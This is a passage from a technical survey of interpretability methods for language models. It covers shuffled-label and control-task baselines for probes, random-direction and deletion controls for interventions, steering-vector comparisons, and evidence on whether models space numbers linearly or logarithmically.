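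In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of 29 numbers with a repeating pattern of differences. They fitted least-squares probes on 4,500 sequences and tested them on 500. Some probes read the difference between two successive numbers from the hidden state at token 27, and others read the last number from the hidden state at token 57. For the difference, R² rose above 0.8 after layer 7. For the last number, it was close to 1 in the early layers and then declined. The control probes for the difference had a negative R², which the researchers interpreted as no meaningful linear relationship.

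The real scores are stronger evidence than the contrast with the controls. At this ratio of examples to dimensions, a held-out R² of 0.8 requires that the best linear rule explain about 98% of the variance. The formula predicts a negative R² whenever the best linear rule explains less than about 91%. Heavy-tailed hidden states, or software that drops low-variance directions, would change these figures somewhat.

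Chowdhury and colleagues also describe their control in two ways. In the plot caption they call the labels shuffled, but in the method section they describe probes that predict the true target from the hidden state at the other token. If the second description is right, the negative scores do not show that the information is absent at that token. The poor control scores for the last number fit shuffled labels better. In the paper's example, the numbers at the two tokens are 409 and 450, while the data set ranges from 0 to 999, so a hidden state that encodes the first number should predict the second fairly well.

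### Correlates and shuffling within blocks

Shuffling the targets breaks their link with the quantity and with everything correlated with it, so a probe that reads only a correlate, such as digit count, will also beat the shuffles. The medical study concludes from its shuffles that the probe reads correctness and not spurious structure, but shuffling cannot rule out that it reads some other property that correct answers tend to share. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) treats its shuffles only as a test of whether the score depends on the labels, not of whether it is free from confounding. The spread of the shuffled scores also matters. In that paper, the probe for two kinds of dementia had an AUROC of 0.670, against a shuffled mean of 0.517, but the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106 and p was 0.099.

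If the correlate is known, one can shuffle targets within blocks of examples that share its value. A probe trained on the shuffled targets can still learn whatever the correlate predicts about the target.

| Shuffle within | What the shuffled probe can still use | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | Nothing | Some relationship between hidden states and targets |
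| Prompt template | Different average targets for different templates | More than recognition of the template |
| Digit length | The link between length and magnitude | More than length |
| Country or century | The average of each group | Information about differences within groups |

The null is much higher in the lower rows. With plenty of data, shuffling within each digit length should give about the same R² as digit count alone, which was 0.99 for the logarithms of numbers with two to ten digits. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of control when they used random numbers of matching length as targets. For years of death, nearly all the variance lies between centuries, so even a probe that orders people perfectly within each century could have an R² only slightly above that of the shuffles. The correlation within centuries would be a better score for that test.

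In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed language models' output weights for each token to find categories of meaning, such as animals. As one control, they shuffled the category labels within blocks of tokens that had several similar surface properties, such as frequency and length.

The choice of block, the group within which labels are shuffled, also determines which explanations the control can rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) inserted hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Their probes predicted which hidden states would produce the correct answer. Hidden states from earlier tokens succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading the position. When they shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same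 position, the mean AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real labels. Position therefore explains little of the score. But each question has only one hidden state per position, so this shuffle always moves labels between questions, and a probe that only recognised easy questions would still pass the test. Shuffling labels within each question would test for that.

When a number appears in several sentences, the shuffle should also give all of its rows the same new target. If 26 numbers appear in five sentences each, shuffling the 130 rows separately gives each number up to five different targets. A probe can learn the real targets from the number's identity but not these shuffled ones, so it will score higher on the real targets even if the hidden states contain no information about magnitude.

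### Control tasks and selectivity

Moving whole numbers resembles an older method. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task by recognising words and memorising their tags. After an ordinary shuffle, two occurrences of a word have unrelated tags, so no probe can beat chance on new data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, a description that would fit either procedure.

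Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task might come from its greater capacity to memorise.

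The equivalent control for numbers assigns each number the value of another and keeps that assignment fixed across sentences. If a probe can distinguish 26 numbers, it can score close to 1 on new sentences with any such assignment, so its selectivity will be close to zero. If the mean hidden states for the 26 numbers lay exactly on a straight line, a probe could explain on average only 1/25 of the variance of the reassigned values. This control would also suit the sequence study, where the differences took only 18 values across 4,500 training examples.

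When each name occurs only once, giving each name its own random label is the same as an ordinary shuffle, so these names need a different control. For latitude, one could assign each country a random latitude and use it for every name in that country. A high score would show that a probe can do well by adding up country features. Other targets have no natural unit, like a word, that could be given random labels. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for parts of speech but compared their news-topic probes with an untrained network.

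Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity as a way of choosing probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state R and a property T, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Every probe gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

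where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, a measure of its prediction error. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task almost perfectly. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorisation is a real part of knowing a language.

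They instead measure how much more information a hidden state has than a vector that ignores context. For parts of speech, their estimates were higher for the language model BERT than for static word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9%.

The objection is convincing if the question is whether information is present at all. But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, as long as different inputs have different hidden states, the hidden states of a sentence contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. The name "Karl Popper" determines a birth year, so by this measure even an untrained network would have full information about that year. A numeric probe tests only whether a weighted sum recovers the year and works for people outside the training set. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, and that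 simple probes may reveal how information is structured. If the probe has to be linear anyway, the control score is still useful for measuring how well it can do by recognising identities, but it is not a good criterion for choosing λ.

The control score also depends on more than the probe, so selectivity can change between layers or models even when the probe stays the same. With the same linear probe, Hewitt and Liang's control accuracy fell from 71.2% at ELMo's first layer to 65.2% at its second, probably because word identity is harder to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method reached 74.5% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested that it relied less on the probe's own learning than other methods did.

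### Principal components and value means

Shuffling the targets does not change the principal components of all hidden states, because their covariance matrix does not involve the targets. Shuffling can only test a later step that uses the targets, such as choosing the component that correlates best with the quantity. That choice has to be repeated for each shuffle.

Shuffling does change the value means. Each becomes the average of m random hidden states, where m is now the number of examples per value. The covariance of the means is then about Σ/m, so their first principal component tends towards that of all hidden states.

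The share of variance is a poor score for this test. In the earlier example with 400 examples per value, the first component of the real means is the encoding direction, with a variance of 4 and a share of 94%. After shuffling, the first component is the nuisance direction, with a variance of 0.25 but a share of 96%. It is therefore better to compare the variances themselves. A large gap between the variances shows that the means differ by more than sampling noise, but it doesn't show that they follow the order of the values.

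### Shuffled directions in interventions

A probe fitted to shuffled labels also provides a direction for a control intervention. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, changed how language models assign blame by shifting hidden states along probe directions for properties such as intention. As controls, they made shifts of the same length along a shuffled-label probe's direction and along a random direction. The equal length matters because hidden states vary little along a shuffled least-squares direction, so swapping one state's component along it for another's would hardly change the state.

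*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the shuffled-label control as stricter than a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the hidden states, because it tests whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect. For ridge regression and LDA, a direction fitted to shuffled labels includes the method's tilt towards low-variance components, which a covariance-matched random direction lacks. For a mean difference, the two controls are nearly the same, because the difference between the averages of two random groups has covariance (1/n_high + 1/n_low)Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states.

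## Random-direction controls

"Random-direction control" can refer to two tests. In a reading test, researchers project hidden states onto randomly drawn directions and score how well the projections predict the quantity. In an intervention test, they delete, swap or add a random direction while the model runs, and compare the effect on the output with the effect of doing the same with the probe's direction.

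### Reading from random directions

A random direction is a vector of d independent normal random numbers divided by its length. When d = 4,096, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 0.016, but it can still predict better than chance. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reports that random directions identified the more pleasant of two situations about 60% of the time in later layers, compared with 83% for logistic regression.

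The reason is that a random projection shrinks signal and noise alike. Under the working model h = μ + a·y + ε, the quantity contributes an average variance of σ_y²‖a‖²/d along a random direction, where σ_y² is the variance of y. The total variance along that direction averages tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The dimension d cancels, so after fitting a slope and a constant, the expected R² is about

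σ_y²‖a‖² / tr(Σ).

The average R² of random directions is about equal to the share of the hidden states' total variance that comes from the quantity. If the share is 4%, the average is about 0.04, and one in twenty random directions has an R² above 0.15, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or ten thousand. The scores vary more if a few components dominate the variance.

The 60% also depends on the post having oriented every direction towards higher utility. Otherwise the average would be 50%, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and give opposite predictions. If the differences between paired hidden states are normally distributed, an average of 60% after orientation implies that the mean difference accounts for about a tenth of their average squared length. With a numeric target, the fitted slope sets the sign of each direction.

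Fitting a probe to projections onto many random directions instead measures how much information survives compression, so its score is not a null baseline. If a probe on all 4,096 coordinates has an R² of 0.99 and nuisance variation is equally strong in every direction, a probe on 410 random projections would still have an R² of about 0.91. The R² would be about 0.50 with 41 projections and 0.02 with one. Even less is lost when there are few examples. For example, a probe could still fit any 26 targets exactly from Cacioli's 26 averaged hidden states after projection onto 25 random directions. These scores are a useful comparison for a probe on the same number of principal components.

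### What an intervention control should match

If the hidden states have d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of their variance. For 3 dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.07%, while the first three principal components may contain most of the variance. Deleting those components changes the hidden states far more than deleting three random directions, so a larger effect on the output may be due only to the size of the change.

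The imbalance can also go the other way. In the birth-year data from Llama-2-7B, one component is so large that a random direction has more variance on average than either the ridge or the least-squares direction. What the control should match depends on how the intervention moves the hidden state:

| Intervention | Distance moved | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting k directions | The length of the component being deleted | Number of directions and variance within the subspace |
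| Swapping a component between two inputs | The difference between their projections | Variance along the direction |
| Adding a fixed vector | The vector's length | Length, or the effect on unrelated text |

To match variance, Jiang drew 10,000 random unit vectors and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. This is feasible in 128 dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions, few random vectors may come close to matching the variance of a probe direction that has tens of times the average.

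Another option is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses the difference between two such vectors. It avoids pushing one hidden state towards another because doing so also subtracts the original hidden state, making comparisons with other directions unfair.

### Deleting a direction does not delete the quantity

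Jiang's *Refit the Probe* examines the most common intervention test, which deletes the probe's direction and measures how much task accuracy drops. Researchers take a large drop as evidence that the model relies on the quantity, and no drop as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the quantity from the hidden state.

Jiang tested this assumption on 60 small networks, each with four layers and 128-dimensional hidden states. They included transformers and recurrent networks such as Mamba. The networks tracked the parity of a binary string, the result of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered hidden states. For bracket depth in the transformer, accuracy stayed at 1.000. For parity in Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's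 accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Recovery was also still possible after Jiang deleted all the directions of a probe with several classes.

Jiang explains this with a hidden state that contains the target twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The effect on the task depends on which copy the later layers use. Task accuracy collapses if they use the first, although y is still present, but doesn't change if they use the second, even though the model needs y.

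The same example shows why the choice of direction matters. The mean difference between high and low values of y is proportional to (1, 1), and deleting that direction removes both copies, leaving (0, 0).

Deleting a single direction removed between 0 and 4.9% of the small networks' accuracy above chance on parity and permutations, but nearly a third of the transformer's on brackets. An appendix gives larger losses, from 19 to 69%, for parity and brackets. In both versions, deleting random directions of matched variance barely reduced accuracy, so the amount of variance deleted does not explain the losses. The losses show that the model is sensitive to that direction, but they do not show that it requires the quantity.

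Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the quantity more thoroughly. INLP fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) had already combined this method with a test of the model's behaviour. Jiang compared the resulting accuracy losses with those from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension, and compared the small networks after deleting the same number of directions from each. The table includes two pretrained models with 768-dimensional hidden states, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Each loss is the share of above-chance accuracy lost, averaged over four runs.

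| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Small transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Small Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets | Small transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
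| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For parity, deleting the larger subspace reverses the conclusion from single directions. Mamba-130M lost 0.02% when one direction was deleted and 89% when the larger subspace was deleted. For brackets, deleting random subspaces was also destructive, so the comparison is clearer with fewer dimensions. With 32 directions deleted, the small transformer lost 83% for the probe directions and 4% for random ones.

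Jiang matched the dimension of the subspaces but not their variance. This hardly matters for parity in the small transformer, where 96 random directions out of 128 hold on average 75% of the variance and deleting them lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Random deletion probably just weakens the signal there, and the signal's sign is enough to determine a two-valued answer. In the pretrained models, the random subspaces held on average only 18% and 33% of the variance in the parity tests. A subspace of leading principal components would have been a stricter control.

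The deletion was also incomplete. The new probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs with these pretrained models, so Jiang treats their losses as lower bounds. In one run of the small Mamba on parity, the new probe was close to chance but the model solved the task as well as before, so a failed linear probe does not guarantee that the model has lost the information.

Matched controls also matter when comparing layers. Deleting the parity probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random direction at 10 of 12 layers in Pythia-160M and 22 of 24 in Mamba-130M. Mamba-130M's bracket probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction there did 0.7% damage, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

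INLP can delete many more directions than necessary. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a two-valued property, making the two group averages equal is enough. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that achieves this. The edit rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the subspace that correlates with the target, and reverses the rescaling. For parity or a single numeric target, that subspace has one dimension, whereas INLP removed dozens.

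*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the precision of the edit affects the random control. Random projections damaged the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, but not more than LEACE or mean projection, which deletes the difference between group means. For these two methods, the guarantee of removal holds only for linear classifiers and the data used to compute the edit. In the utility experiment, a new classifier was at chance after either edit when it used the same training examples, but above chance when it used fresh ones. The check with a new probe should therefore use separate data.

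### Adding random vectors

The usual control for an intervention that adds a vector is a random vector of the same length. Zhu and colleagues used this control in the experiment that increased Mistral-7B's answers to addition problems in 73% of cases. Their baselines replaced the ridge direction with a random direction or with the direction of the hidden state itself.

The baseline using the hidden state's own direction is easy to beat, because it mainly lengthens the hidden state and the next layer normalises its input. A random vector is a better comparison, but its expected score is above zero. If adding random vectors changed every answer and was equally likely to raise or lower it, it would succeed half the time.

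The effect also depended on the layer. For 2,936 + 3,519, adding the ridge direction at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer from 6,455 to 12,515. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and at layers 25 to 30 it changed nothing. When Zhu and colleagues tried to set the answer to a particular value by shifting the probe's output by the required amount, the model kept its original answer. They suspect that the shift moved the hidden state out of its valid subspace. The step may also have been too short, because changing the probe's output by δ takes a step of length δ/‖w‖, which can be far shorter than the main experiment's step of 2 when the weights are large. The experiment therefore supports the claim that moving along the direction makes the answer larger, but not that the size of the step predicts how much larger.

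Random vectors can also damage a model's output instead of leaving it unchanged. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) steered a Gemma model that rates text. Mean differences raised its expected rating from 3.48 to 3.82, while ten sets of random vectors of the same lengths lowered it to between 1.90 and 2.80. The random vectors changed the rating more than the mean differences did, so a comparison based only on the size of the change would have favored the random vectors.

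Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because it may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the vector. The real direction was a mean difference meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. It shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 units of log-odds. The table compares the real direction with 320 control directions of each kind.

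| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random direction within the first eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mean difference with labels randomly swapped within pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real direction's effect, even though they were almost perpendicular to it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect. A larger effect than random directions is therefore no evidence that the chosen direction is the only one that works, or that it is close to the one the model uses. The experiment covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

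The controls with swapped labels came closest to matching the real direction because many of them pointed along it. If all pairs differed by exactly the same vector, swapping labels at random would give that vector or its opposite, so the control would test the same direction as the treatment. A mean difference between shuffled groups has the same problem when the quantity is numeric, because the covariance of the hidden states includes the variance that the quantity contributes along the direction a. The four draws that beat the real direction had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines, which can be computed without running the model again.

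Averaging over shuffled directions can hide their overlap with the real one, because they point along it as often as against it and their effects can cancel. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), mean differences moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, while controls matched by length, by shuffled labels or by KL divergence averaged close to zero. The spread of individual effects is more informative than the average, but the study had only 20 directions per control to estimate it.

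### Effects through an unused pathway

A direction can pass all these controls and still not be the one the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first unit has zero weight in the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

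Inputs 1 and 5 have hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The direction does not involve the third unit. The component along it varies between inputs because of the first unit, which the output ignores, and the replacement transfers that variation to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

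Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people with the name that appeared only once, and they trained a direction to change its representation of which name came first. They compared the residual stream with the hidden units of one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The table shows how much swapping each component reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

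| Component swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, swapping only the component along the direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole vector did not shift the output in the intended way. At least three quarters of the dimensions there cannot affect the output, which leaves plenty of variation to transfer. The residual stream is less vulnerable, because everything earlier layers have computed for a token passes through it. No direction there was disconnected from all later layers, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on three relevant attention heads.

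Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They point out that swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components can share a signal, so one of them need not change the answer by itself.

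Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts rejects the third unit of the toy network, although that unit alone carries the input to the output. After they removed its disconnected part, the swap gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is 1.8 only if the remaining vector is left at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, the vector gives 5, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in the toy network with either scaling.

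Swapping the whole hidden state is a useful additional check for a numeric probe. If swapping one direction has a large effect but swapping the whole state has little, the direction may be working through a normally inactive pathway. A random direction would not reveal this, because it rarely combines the two parts that the effect requires.

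## Judging whether a quantity lies on a line or a curve, and how it is spaced

Papers use the word "linear" for three claims. The weakest, and the only one a probe's R² tests, is that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries predicts the quantity. A stronger one is that the hidden states follow a straight line as the quantity grows. The third is that the spacing is even, so that equal differences, such as 10 to 20 and 90 to 100, move the hidden state by equal distances. If equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, move it by equal distances instead, the spacing is logarithmic.

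### How a probe can change the spacing

Suppose the average hidden states for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are (x, x²), where x is log₁₀ of the number, so the first coordinate is exactly logarithmic. The table shows the predictions of two least-squares probes fitted to the raw number.

| Number | Hidden state | Prediction from first coordinate | Prediction from both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | −185 | 37 |
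| 10 | (1, 1) | 123 | −99 |
| 100 | (2, 4) | 432 | 209 |
| 1,000 | (3, 9) | 741 | 964 |

The first probe has an R² of 0.68 and the second has 0.96. Neither coordinate spaces the numbers evenly, and the second probe puts 10 below 1, but someone who saw only the R² of 0.96 might conclude that the model spaces numbers evenly.

To see why this happens, write the value means as a curve,

φ(y) = u₁f₁(y) + u₂f₂(y) + … + u_K f_K(y),

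where each u_k is a direction and each f_k is a function of the quantity. A probe with weights w predicts

wᵀφ(y) + b = (wᵀu₁)f₁(y) + … + (wᵀu_K)f_K(y) + b.

The fit can produce any weighted sum of the functions f_k by adjusting w. In the example, these functions are x and x², and adding a third coordinate x³ would allow a perfect fit to any four targets. A high R² shows that the chosen scale is close to one of these sums, but other scales can also give a high R².

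Fitting a probe on each of two scales and comparing their scores helps a little in judging the spacing. In the example, a probe for x has an R² of 1, which is higher than 0.96. But the scores also depend on how the targets are distributed. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used PLS to predict the gap between two metric lengths from hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The gap was much easier to predict on a logarithmic scale than on the raw one. This is weak evidence about the spacing of the hidden states, because the longest lengths dominate the squared error on the raw scale.

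### The dispute over logarithmic spacing

Zhu and colleagues fitted every probe to log₂ of the number, so they showed that a linear rule can read the logarithm, although their paper's title states that language models encode the value of numbers linearly. A neural-network probe did no better on this target. They did not test whether the raw value would fit as well, or measure distances between hidden states. Cacioli mistakenly says they found that linear targets work better than logarithmic ones.

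AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, set out to measure the spacing directly. They gave models prompts in which several numbers each appear on both sides of an equals sign, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They took the hidden state at this last sign, where the model is about to repeat the number, and kept only the cases in which it did so correctly. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. AlQuabeh and colleagues projected the hidden states onto one direction, averaged the projections in each group, and fitted the steps between neighbouring averages with

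step i ≈ α·βⁱ.

The scaling rate index, β, is 10 if the projection is proportional to the number, because each step is then ten times the last. If the projection is proportional to the logarithm, all steps are equal and β is 1. A value below 1 means that the projection compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm does.

They found the direction either by PCA or by PLS with the raw number as the target. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random letter strings of the same token length as the numbers. The table gives β, with the layer in brackets. They chose the layer where the first principal component explained the largest share of the variance, or where PLS had its highest R².

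| Model | PCA, numbers | PCA, letters | PLS, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 (3) | 1.21 (1) | 2.62 (5) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 (8) | 0.53 (11) | 4.65 (1) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 (18) | 0.80 (5) | 1.15 (17) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 (3) | 0.60 (14) | 14.87 (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 (1) | 0.16 (1) | 2.00 (4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 (4) | 0.47 (1) | 1.93 (6) |

In every model, PLS gave a higher index than PCA. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to the target, which shifts the PLS direction towards coordinates that grow with the raw number. The same effect appears in the four-number example, where the first coordinate has an index of 1 but the predictions of the probe with an R² of 0.96 have an index of about 3.7. The use of different layers for PLS and PCA could also contribute, though probably not much in GPT-2, where the two layers are adjacent and the index still doubles.

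PCA does not give a neutral measure of spacing either. In the example, the first component has an index of about 1.8 and mostly follows x², because that coordinate has more variance. In Llama-2-7B, the first component held 60% of the variance, so its index of 0.83 does not measure spacing in the other 40%.

The letter strings raise a more serious problem because length alone can explain the compression. If a model splits numbers into digits, each power of ten adds one token, so a hidden state that encodes only the token count has an index of exactly 1. In Pythia, letters had almost the same index as numbers, and their projections were nearly as well ordered (a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.94 for numbers). In Mistral, the letters were also well ordered and were more compressed than the numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the first component explained about twice as much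 variance for numbers as for letters in most models. This suggests that numbers have additional structure, but not that this structure produces the compression.

The meaning of the index also depends on how the answers are grouped. For birth years in Llama-3.1-8B, AlQuabeh and colleagues divided the answers into four equally sized groups and reported an index of 0.50, which they interpreted as strong compression. If those groups cover equal numbers of years, even spacing would give an index of 1 and a logarithmic code for the years 1000 to 2000 would give about 0.84, so 0.50 would be too low for either.

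### Distances between value means

Cacioli avoided choosing a direction by measuring distances between the averaged hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. This is a better test of spacing than a probe's R². For each of the 325 pairs, Cacioli compared the distance d with two formulas:

d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂| and d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|.

In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the linear formula explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic formula fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral-7B, with two different measures of distance. It also fit better for durations and spatial distances. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli tested only on numbers, it again fit better, but at most layers it explained no more than about 54% of the variance.

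Distances along a bent curve can level off, which would count against the linear formula even if the numbers were evenly spaced. This does not affect Cacioli's rank correlations, because they depend only on which pairs are farther apart. In Llama, the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in logarithm was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the differences in raw value.

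These results show that large numbers lie closer together than they would if evenly spaced, but not that the spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would give similar correlations. The choice of numbers makes other forms of compression particularly hard to rule out. The list has nine values from 1 to 9, ten from 10 to 90 and seven from 100 to 1,000, so a number's place in the list predicts its logarithm with an R² of 0.99. Any code that separates neighbours in this list by roughly equal distances will therefore look logarithmic. A third formula, which uses powers instead of logarithms, gave an exponent of about 0.01 for numbers, which makes it practically the same as a logarithm. For durations in Llama, this power formula fitted best at 9 of the 16 layers.

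The spacing may have little to do with how the model compares numbers. Cacioli shifted hidden states along a ridge direction for log magnitude and measured the change in the model's choice between two quantities. The change was 4.1 times as large as for random directions at layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, but only 1.2 times as large at layer 23, where the pattern was strongest. The probe direction was not unique, so other directions at layer 23 might have had more effect.

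The evidence from smaller ranges is mixed. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) applied PCA to the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside several vision-language models. In the stronger group, a logarithmic curve fitted positions along the first component with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. In the weaker group, the figures were 0.43 and 0.34, and the order of the numbers was much less clear. In the three stronger models with published details, the first component explained only 27 to 35% of the variance.

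*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. It tested for a size effect, in which larger neighbours, such as 8 and 9, have more similar hidden states than smaller ones, such as 1 and 2. BERT showed this effect in every task. Qwen2.5-Math showed it when the number was the answer to "bigger than" but not "lower than", and when the number came after another number but not before one. If spacing depends on the sentence, a single prompt template cannot show how a model spaces numbers in general. The short range also makes linear and logarithmic spacing hard to tell apart, since a straight line fitted to the logarithms of 1 to 9 explains 91% of their variance.

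### Testing for a straight line

One can test for straightness by reversing the regression and predicting the value means from the quantity. The score is the share of the value means' variance, summed over all coordinates, that the quantity explains. This fit has no readout weights, so it cannot combine several coordinates into a new scale. In the four-number example, the logarithm explains 93% of the variance and the raw number explains 87%. Using both x and x² as predictors raises the share to 100%, and this gain over the best single scale shows that the points lie on a curve.

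Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use the same regression on individual examples and call it reverse predictivity. In a simulation, they passed two numbers through a fixed set of 256 cosine waves and then through a small neural network. Even with random weights, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 output features. The reverse regression, from the numbers to the features, explained only about 20% of the features' variance. After training, it explained 99% with a penalty on large weights and 78% without one, although the probe's R² was 1.000 in both cases.

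A random network can therefore compute enough different functions of its input for a probe to succeed even if the quantity has no straight axis. But a low reverse score has several possible explanations. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a representation that encodes the quantity faithfully along a curve also scores low. Nuisance variation also lowers the score when it is computed on individual hidden states, and for a single quantity the score cannot exceed the first principal component's share of the variance. Averaging the hidden states for each value of the quantity reduces the effect of nuisance variation.

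Mean differences can also show whether the quantity lies on a line or a curve. In the example, the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 5). They point 45°, 72° and 79° from the first axis, whereas on a straight line all three would point the same way. Sampling noise also makes measured steps differ in direction, so the check requires comparing these differences in angle with the angle between two estimates of the same step, computed from separate halves of the data.

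### A curve for counting characters

A probe can have an excellent score even when the code it reads is clearly curved, as in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires the model to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

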